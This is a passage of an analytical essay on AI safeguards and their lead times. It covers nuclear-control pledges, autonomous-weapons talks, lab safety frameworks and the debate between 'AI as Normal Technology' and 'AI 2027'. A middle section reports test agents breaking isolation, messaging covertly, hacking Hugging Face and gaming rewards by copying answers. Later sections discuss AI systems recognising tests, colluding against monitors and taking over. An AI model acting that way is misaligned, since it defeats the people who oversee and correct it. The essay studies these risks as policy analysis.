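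China followed two years later, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the American one because it doesn't cover the information that reaches the leader or how officers carry out the order. Vaddi considers it a win that both governments published the same sentence after a meeting, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. The American pledge has at least survived a change of president. Congress wrote a version into its defence act for 2025, and the Trump administration repeated the pledge in May 2026.

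The talks on autonomous weapons have gone much worse. At the review conference in November 2026, a clear majority of states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the week as the majority made concessions to Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations.

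Løvold, whose organisation favours a treaty, calls the result a setback. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" because the experts who draft the instrument can still recommend making it binding, Anews reported. That step would need consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members could block it. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

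More than a decade of discussion did not remove the reason for that opposition. McGuire has opposed bans on fully autonomous weapons because McGuire thinks the United States will probably need them at some point. Agreement might have been easier in 2014, when fewer armies had tried such weapons in war, but every member could veto an agreement then too.

Ordinary legislation can also be slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review. Illinois's AI audits will not begin until 2028.

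| Rule | First step | Result by late November 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pledge on nuclear decisions | Commission's recommendation, January 2021 | In official policy, October 2022 | 1 year 9 months |
| US–China statement on nuclear decisions | Same recommendation, January 2021 | Both leaders affirmed it, November 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | First duties due December 2027 | 6 years 8 months, if the EU keeps to the date |
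| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Talks began in 2014 | None, with an instrument due by 2028 | 12 years so far |

The two nuclear rows show how long it took to agree on wording. Lead time also includes the time until a safeguard works in practice, so the true lead times are longer. The Arms Control Association says that nuclear states have not agreed on limits for using AI tools in nuclear operations and are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

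All four cases support the claim that some safeguards take years. They give less support to the hope that starting early will be enough, because the weapons talks started first and have achieved least. The number of parties that had to consent, and how much they stood to lose from the rule, seem to have mattered more than the starting date.

### Company promises that held and failed

A company can adopt a rule without asking anyone else. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework sets out how OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and which safeguards it requires. The later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level.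 A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

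On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed this threshold. It was the company's first model to do so, two years and nine months after the framework first appeared. In one expert assessment, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack.

Because of the promise, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and at first gave its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also uses separate monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may mistakenly slow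 or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security.

Still, the rule never required OpenAI to give up the model. The company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the result. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework by then. OpenAI may well make the rules stricter after what it learned that summer, but outsiders can place only limited trust in a rule that OpenAI can change just as it starts to matter.

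Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The new condition resembles the result of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who knows its rivals' capabilities cuts precautions as its lead shrinks. The change weakens the promise when competition is closest, which is when outsiders would most want it to hold.

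Anthropic paused some of its work later that year, so dropping the pledge did not rule out stopping. Its old promise also required more than OpenAI's. OpenAI had to accept a few weeks' delay and restrict some features, while Anthropic might have had to pause indefinitely while others moved ahead. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the weapons talks and the nuclear pledge also suggest that early promises are kept most reliably when they require little sacrifice.

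### What was missing before the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents taking the test should have worked in isolation. Instead, they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems, apparently in an attempt to do well in the test. OpenAI had several chances to stop them, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*:

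- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents on the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the agents' message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, an outage on the board set off another security incident.
- On 11 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

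OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first sign and the attack, and two weeks after the alarm. This was enough time to stop a test, and stopping it needed no treaty or new technology. The staff on call had the authority to stop the test and looked into the alarm, but they seem not to have understood what the alarm meant.

Two safeguards that an outsider might have expected failed or were missing. The test depended on isolation, which failed, and the agents ran without the protections that OpenAI used for its public products. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those protections would have prevented the incident. If it is right, OpenAI had already built the safeguard but did not use it where its models were practising attacks.

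The training may have made matters worse. Sabin reports that models sometimes received rewards after exploiting parts of their environment in ways OpenAI had not intended. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was meant to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task.

OpenAI's framework didn't close the gap either. It required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company had not yet placed any model there, so the requirement did not apply to the models that broke out. The people who set that threshold reasonably expected danger to rise with capability, but the agents did serious damage below it. A simpler rule would have helped more, such as stopping any test in which supposedly isolated agents start to communicate.

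Both sides of the larger dispute can cite this incident. Researchers had warned for years that AI might escape from tests, so people who urge preparation can say that the danger was real and the preparation inadequate. Critics can answer that a company full of people who talk about superintelligence failed at fairly ordinary security. The person on call had not received the warnings in a form she could act on, such as a list of signs and how to respond to each.

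Outsiders still have limited knowledge of the incident. Jackson and Ford report that three outside researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. The researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read this material. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not let them use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

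OpenAI has since tested whether newer models would behave the same way. In a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards pursued them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The improvement looks large, but some models can now recognise tests, so a perfect score in a simulation is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### When a written promise stands in for control

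A pledge can reassure people without giving anyone control. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists functions of nuclear command other than the decision to launch, including managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring threats and carrying out orders. A government could use AI in all of these and still say truthfully that a human makes the launch decision. One speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* argued that AI was suitable for almost the whole system except the authority to release weapons without human supervision, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate.

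Suppose a president has five minutes to decide. An AI system has combined the satellite and radar data into a single estimate, a 97% chance that an attack is under way, and recommends a response. She approves it. She was in the loop and had full authority, but she had almost no means of judging whether the estimate was right. If Petrov had received only a combined estimate, he would not have seen that the satellites showed missiles and the radar did not. He would have lost his cue to doubt the warning, like the operators in Davidovic's example who lost sight of the object that looked like a school bus.

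The American pledge is better than most in this respect because it covers the actions that inform the president's decision. But an analyst might satisfy it by forwarding a machine's estimate unread. Control could also weaken after the president decides. Vaddi imagines a future president who approves a general option and leaves autonomous weapons to find individual targets. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems that work this way today. Congress adopted wording that calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, which may require more human involvement at that stage.

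McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to demand no AI anywhere in nuclear command, because AI could greatly improve early warning. If a model detects an attack three minutes sooner and the president can still see the separate evidence behind its estimate, she has more control than before. The pledges don't distinguish this use from one that hides the evidence.

Promises can also lapse. CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) welcomed the American pledge but called such commitments "time and circumstance dependent". A government that sees no need to automate today might change its mind if a rival's missiles left it less time to respond. Anthropic similarly changed its policy because it came to see its promise as too great a disadvantage in a close race.

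More precise wording would help a little. In an article on AI and nuclear command, Lin (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they direct attention to what the person is supposed to do. Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements, complaining that international law doesn't clearly define it. Lin doubts that countries will agree to limit AI in nuclear weapons anyway, since even very intrusive inspections might not show whether they were complying.

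Governments can still do a lot without a treaty. Lin thinks each country can reduce the risks of its own use, for example by preferring applications that leave time for human review. A government could require that officers see satellite and radar warnings separately. It could also run exercises in which some alarms are false, to find out whether officers can recognise a false alarm in the few minutes they would really have.

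## Can institutions prepare without assuming superintelligence?

A general doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to order that officers see satellite and radar warnings separately. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of the preparation institutions need doesn't require that belief either. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay has become the main alternative to forecasts of superintelligence.

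"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The paper argues that AI will change society over decades, and that people can keep control of it without scientific breakthroughs or drastic laws. It considers the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. It focuses more on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, because people can refuse to give an AI system power however capable it becomes.

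### Why they expect time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. They think most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, and that how people use it changes slowly. They had earlier listed about 50 applications that predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

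Caution about safety is a large part of why AI is adopted slowly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Habits and buildings also take time to change. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

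If AI spreads like this, institutions can learn from mistakes in small decisions before they hand over large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument to dismiss the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes the world's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. If a robot robbed a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone let it run a factory.

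### Control without approving every decision

Having a person approve every decision is, for Narayanan and Kapoor, an extreme form of oversight with a very limited role. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person becomes a rubber stamp or the organisation loses to a less careful competitor. They are just as sceptical of relying on training to keep an AI system aligned. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

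- auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unusually
- fail-safes put a broken system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, like the extra ones that regulators introduced on stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010
- "least privilege" gives the system access only to what its task requires
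- designers make its actions reversible.

Suppose a benefits agency lets AI decide 5,000 claims a day. The system can't change anyone's bank details. It halts if refusals rise above 10% in a day, claimants can have any refusal reversed within 30 days, and auditors examine 200 random cases each month. Nobody reads most of the decisions, so no person has meaningful control over individual decisions. But the agency has institutional control that an overloaded reviewer can't provide, because it can find out that the system is failing and take the work back.

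Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want such methods, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

They admit that social media turned out differently. After a crash everyone knows whose car it was, but nobody can easily prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed a particular teenager. The argument therefore works best where harm is visible and drives away the company's customers. It hardly applies to a foreigner whose visa the US State Department cancels by mistake, since she isn't the department's customer and the department may not mind the error.

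Preparing without assuming superintelligence may not protect human control in war. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. They were right to say so openly, but their essay therefore gives no assurance about human control when an officer has 600 targets to approve.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

They advise policymakers to build resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

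Training a model to refuse to write phishing emails would either block honest customers or miss thieves, because a marketer and a thief can request the same persuasive email. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training, by contrast, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA makes a bioweapon harder to build, whether or not its builder uses AI.

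Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets
- building the expertise and transparency that good policy depends on
- setting up early-warning systems, incident reporting and defences against known risks
- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

They say that the first three groups would help whatever happens to AI, while the last could make a superintelligence harder to control.

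Nonproliferation has the opposite weakness. If a government licensed only two companies to build advanced models, inspectors would have two sites to watch instead of 200, a great advantage if superintelligence is coming. But if AI is a normal technology, every hospital and ministry would now depend on two suppliers. A flaw in either model would expose all its customers at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Whoever controlled the two companies would also gain enormous influence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people using AI to exploit or dominate others, so in their view drastic measures based on superintelligence would make the most likely dangers worse.

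They also reject deciding by estimating the probability of each future and weighing its consequences, because nobody has records of AI catastrophes comparable to the accident records insurers use to price car insurance. They instead advise governments to choose policies that would remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

Their support for open models is hard to reconcile with this advice. They want governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it could only change course for later models.

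### The reply from the authors of "AI 2027"

The best-known opposing forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in the same month and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate most of its research, which then goes ten times faster. The agents build a superhuman AI researcher during a race with China, and by the end of 2027 there is a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals. By November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected such systems somewhat later than they had in April.

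Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their claims.

Critics reply that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Careful hospitals may reject a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in their newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures exaggerate risky use. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

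Slow adoption in hospitals is little comfort, though, to someone who fears that a laboratory will hand its research over to AI. The AI Futures Project is mostly concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can give its newest model to its own researchers the day it finishes training, and few regulations restrict this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect real-world testing to limit the speed of progress. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently from experience might not need decades either. If so, people would see fewer small failures before deciding whether to trust it with something important. Companies also don't always wait to see small failures before releasing a system. In 2025,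 after X updated its chatbot Grok, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X put it back into service after a short break.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether people can control an AI system that isn't aligned. Kapoor and Narayanan say that controlling one "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project accepts that auditing, monitoring and access limits are valuable while AI is close to human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it expects such methods to fail against much more capable AI, just as a strong password stops an ordinary thief but is little use against a determined intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies don't rely on computer security alone either, because they also have to know whether their own employees are working for the enemy.

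Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have advantages too, since they can examine the inside of a suspect system and use other AI systems to detect deception. Using AI to detect deception works only if the AI doing the checking is trustworthy. In the worst version of "AI 2027", the American and Chinese systems are ordered to guard against each other but strike a deal instead.

The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 challenges both groups' arguments. The agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI already had ordinary isolation and monitoring that should have stopped them. So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the necessary methods already existed, but they seem to have underestimated how hard it is for an organisation to use them, even one with expert staff and plenty of money.

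Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero and further research could show this. The AI Futures Project compares this to the attitude of some people in early March 2020, who thought that a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to worry about. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider the risk of dying in a nuclear war speculative, even though skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about how high that risk is each year. Covid shows that waiting for certainty can do harm, but pandemics, unlike AI takeovers, had happened many times before.

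Some safeguards take so long that even a distant danger might need early work. The AI Futures Project gives the example of antibiotic resistance, which would be easier to manage if doctors had prescribed more carefully decades ago. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan beyond the world of advanced AI they describe. In their view, someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

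The AI Futures Project also thinks that excluding the armed forces leaves out the centre of any arms race. The US military depends on models from civilian companies, so its needs could stop the government from regulating those companies. The Pentagon's later exclusion of Anthropic makes this more plausible, although it concerned rules that a company set for its customer rather than government rules for companies.

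Kapoor and Narayanan declined to answer point by point because they thought each side was misreading the other through its own assumptions. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

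### What the two groups agree on

The AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies", and in November 2025 members of the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to the statement, some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

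They used the term "strong AGI" for AI that can do almost everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and agree that if it came into use within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think this very unlikely, because they expect such a system to need long experience in the real world.

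They agree on more policy than the public argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues want independent auditors to check advanced models during training and at the end of it. They ask for stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a duty on developers to disclose their safety measures. They say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also say current AI should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

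The ban on autonomous control covers only present systems. According to "AI 2027", it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI later, after rigorous proof that it is safe. "AI as Normal Technology" left out military AI, but its authors signed a statement that covers nuclear weapons.

Both groups say that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it, even though only one expects automated research to produce an explosion of new abilities. A company could have its models designing their own successors for months before officials heard about it, so officials would have no say in whether that work began.

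### What counts as an extraordinary intervention

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (May 2026) praised the idea that AI is a normal technology but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He accepted that the idea fits the economic evidence so far. He was more worried about safety, because AI can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling some products.

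In a reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan name three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated
- it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be. Voluntary testing before release has few, if any, of them, while an emergency order requiring companies to get approval for every model would have all three.

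They concede that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal can use a new model the day it is released. They argue against restrictions here because these would delay the spread only briefly. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it worked as well as it did partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. A government that tried to stop the spread would have to restrict more and more research.

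They also recall that the US government once tried to control encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. The example is a reasonable warning against banning useful tools, but it differs from the case of advanced AI because nobody feared that an encryption program would act by itself.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published two months later, is a proposal from the same team as "AI 2027". It recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as a "verified slowdown" that spreads the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, verification would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, and a secret project using smuggled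 chips couldn't keep up with open projects. The team puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at only 5 to 20%.

The plan would restrict companies before any catastrophe, and many of those companies would have harmed nobody. If the US Senate approved it as a treaty, it would have two of the three features, because it would not bypass normal lawmaking. Whether it could work depends largely on whether the best models keep needing enormous data centres, where inspectors can count the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect training to become cheap, which would make this kind of inspection ineffective.

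### Which measures need the idea of superintelligence

The table compares seven measures. The joint statement directly supports the first four rows, except for their last column. That column and the row on limiting automated research are judgment calls, because neither group has sorted policies by the words needed to explain them.

| Measure | If AI is normal | If superintelligence may be near | Do officials need to hear about superintelligence? |
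|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | Justified, because regulators learn which systems fail | Justified, because early escapes come to light | No |
| Independent audits of advanced models | Justified | Justified | No |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Justified, because AI makes mistakes | Justified, because AI might also be hostile | No |
| Disclosure of fast progress from automated AI research | Justified, because secrecy prevents oversight | Justified, and urgent | No, but they need to know why the speed matters |
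| Limits on automated AI research | Justified for checking results, doubtful for a fixed cap | Justified | Only for a strict or lasting cap |
| Long moratorium on superintelligence | Harmful, because it concentrates power and delays benefits | Justified if inspectors can verify it | Yes |
| Support for open-weight models | Justified | Dangerous once models are capable enough | Only to explain the danger |

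Officials can discuss most of these measures without using the word "superintelligence". The American pledge on nuclear weapons apparently didn't depend on forecasts of superintelligence, and a rule to stop any test in which isolated agents start communicating doesn't require predictions about the future either.

Limits on automated research are a harder test, because letting AI take over a laboratory's research may be one of the few decisions that people can't easily reverse. Part of the case for limits can be made in ordinary language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. An official who has never thought about superintelligence can see the problem with 100,000 new unsupervised workers.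 She might require the laboratory to check a share of their results and keep records of what they change.

She would need a stronger reason to stop the work. Suppose a six-month pause costs a laboratory $20 billion, and that the pause would prevent whatever harm the work might cause. If the main danger is a faulty model, with a 20% chance of costing customers $5 billion, the expected loss is

0.20 × $5 billion = $1 billion,

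and the pause isn't worth it. Now add a 5% chance that the agents escape and do $400 billion of damage by hijacking computers, which is the scale that Amodei has warned about:

$1 billion + 0.05 × $400 billion = $21 billion.

The pause is now only just worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 5% came from, and nobody has a good answer. But the official has to take some view of that danger, because ignoring it amounts to setting the figure at zero. She can do this without mentioning superintelligence, as long as someone tells her plainly what the agents might be able to do.

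The same reasoning doesn't justify a ten-year moratorium, which would cost far more than $20 billion and delay useful medicines and tools. A government would agree to one only if it believed that AI might permanently take control from people or give one country control over the rest. A diplomat could call this "loss of control" or "strong AGI" to avoid arguing about terms, but she would still be making the claim usually associated with the word "superintelligence."

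Plain descriptions of a model's abilities are often better than the word "superintelligence". OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber abilities describes what a model can do, and engineers can test for that. They can't test for superintelligence until somebody defines it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that vocabulary can hide assumptions. An official who replaces the word with a list of abilities exposes those assumptions and may find that she disagrees with some of them.

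Institutions that avoid the word "superintelligence" lose more if they also stop discussing the subject. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo's group tests a proposal by writing out in detail how it would work, which it calls "scenario scrutiny". Someone who does this for a research pause soon has to decide who can order it, how inspectors would recognise a secret project and when work could resume. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such long-range scenarios meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence. A regulator could still use one to rehearse for an unlikely event. If she practises only with failures that today's AI could cause, she may never have to decide whether a laboratory can stop reviewing the research its models do.

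Avoiding the word "superintelligence" doesn't guarantee progress on the easy measures either. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both groups wanted all three. They blame weak government and too many opportunities to block decisions more than talk of superintelligence. The White House accord of September 2026 does provide for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

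Kapoor and Narayanan are also building an early-warning system out of a project that tests AI agents. It is meant to show when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. Governments could decide in advance how to respond to such warnings. For example, a regulator might require weekly audits once AI completes most of a laboratory's experiments without help, and a halt if the auditors can no longer explain the results. She could adopt that rule even if she thought the halt would probably never happen.

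## How does the answer depend on when powerful AI arrives?

A regulator who wants a rule for halting AI research has to decide when to start work on it. Starting now may add to the excitement that speeds AI up, but waiting for convincing evidence may leave her too little time. A small, untested model with invented numbers illustrates how the choice depends on timing.

The model has four quantities, all in years:

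- T is the time until the critical moment if nobody talks about powerful AI before the evidence is clear
- L is the lead time, from first proposal to a working safeguard
- W is the warning time, from convincing evidence to the critical moment
- a is how much sooner the moment comes because of early talk.

Readiness is the time spent preparing divided by the lead time, L, up to a maximum of 100%. Starting now leaves T − a years to prepare, and waiting for the evidence leaves W years. Talking early therefore improves readiness only if T − a is greater than W and W is less than L. The table assumes that L is four years and that talk brings the moment forward by half a year (a = 0.5).

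| Situation | T | W | Readiness if work starts now | Readiness if people wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years left, one year's warning | 3 | 1 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 14 months left, one year's warning | 1.2 | 1 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 15 years left, one year's warning | 15 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 15 years left, five years' warning | 15 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

If powerful AI is three years away, talking about it now lets people start preparing two years before the evidence arrives, but it also brings AI forward by half a year. That leaves them 2.5 years for work that takes four. If powerful AI is 14 months away, the evidence would arrive in about ten weeks anyway. Talking now gives people a ten-week head start but brings AI forward by six months, so they end up less prepared than if no one had talked about it.

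With 15 years left and one year's warning, nobody has to start today. The work can begin

15 − 0.5 − 4 = 10.5 years from now

and still finish in time, but that is three years before the evidence appears. With five years' warning, people can wait for the evidence and still have a year to spare.

### Adding the harm from early deployment

Critics of advanced-AI talk would object that it affects more than readiness, because it also leads people to use unreliable AI in decisions now. Suppose that a critical moment with no safeguards would do 100 units of harm, that each percentage point of readiness prevents one unit, and that each year of early talk does 10 units of harm through premature deployment. Only the years before the evidence arrives count, since everyone would be talking about powerful AI after that.

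If powerful AI is three years away, 1.5 years of early talk causes 15 units of harm and prevents 37.5, so the talk is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if premature deployment did more than 25 units of harm a year.

If powerful AI is 15 years away and there will be one year's warning, starting now means 13.5 years of early talk, which causes 135 units of harm and prevents 75. Starting in 10.5 years prevents the same 75 units but causes only 30. If there will be five years' warning, early talk that starts now causes 95 units of harm and prevents none.

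Each year of preparation adds 25 points of readiness until the safeguard is finished. After that, more talk only adds harm. People who think hype does serious damage every year should therefore want preparation to start as late as is safe, which may still be well before the evidence arrives.

Some early deployment also teaches people how AI fails, so part of the 10 units brings a benefit in return. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) mathematically models the trade-off between using a technology, which reveals its effects but may spread a dangerous one irreversibly, and waiting, which gives people time to learn but delays the benefits. In that model, a cap on how quickly the technology can spread gives the best guaranteed result, however firms learn. A government that set such a cap could discuss superintelligence for years with less harm to ordinary decisions, although it would still have to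 choose the right limit.

### Planning without a date

The regulator doesn't know whether she has three years or 15. Suppose she considers them equally likely and expects one year's warning either way. The table compares three plans against waiting for the evidence, which gives 25% readiness.

| Plan | Average readiness | Average harm from early talk | Net benefit over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
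| Talk from now until the evidence arrives | 81% | 75 | −19 |
| Talk and prepare now, but for four years at most | 81% | 27.5 | +29 |
| Wait 10.5 years, or until the evidence if it comes sooner | 62.5% | 15 | +22.5 |

Doing safety research intensively for four years and then stopping works best, but only if the finished safeguards still work a decade later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when to do safety research, allows for knowledge that becomes less useful as AI improves. After a capability gain of ΔF, the share still useful is e^(−dΔF), where d measures how quickly the knowledge becomes outdated. If d = ln 2, half is still useful after one unit of gain, and an eighth after three.

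The study finds that waiting to do the research is better only if both early knowledge would lose its usefulness and stronger models would make the research more productive. Even then, people are unprotected in the meantime. Research on one model's quirks probably becomes outdated quickly, whereas a rule that officers must see satellite and radar warnings separately could last for decades.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar distinction in 2014. He argued that some work on reducing existential risk is worth more if people do it early, especially choosing a direction and building up a field, while other work is worth more later, when people can see the danger more clearly.

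### How soon?

Forecasts cover every row of the first table. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He also describes an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Ord thinks people with such wide ranges mislead listeners when they name one year.

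Forecasters also revise their dates quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By then, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If the critical moment is when a laboratory hands its research over to AI, this forecast implies that it will probably come within about 14 months.

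Ord still thought in July that transformative AI was likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He and Lifland's group could both be right, because a laboratory might automate its research years before AI transformed the world.

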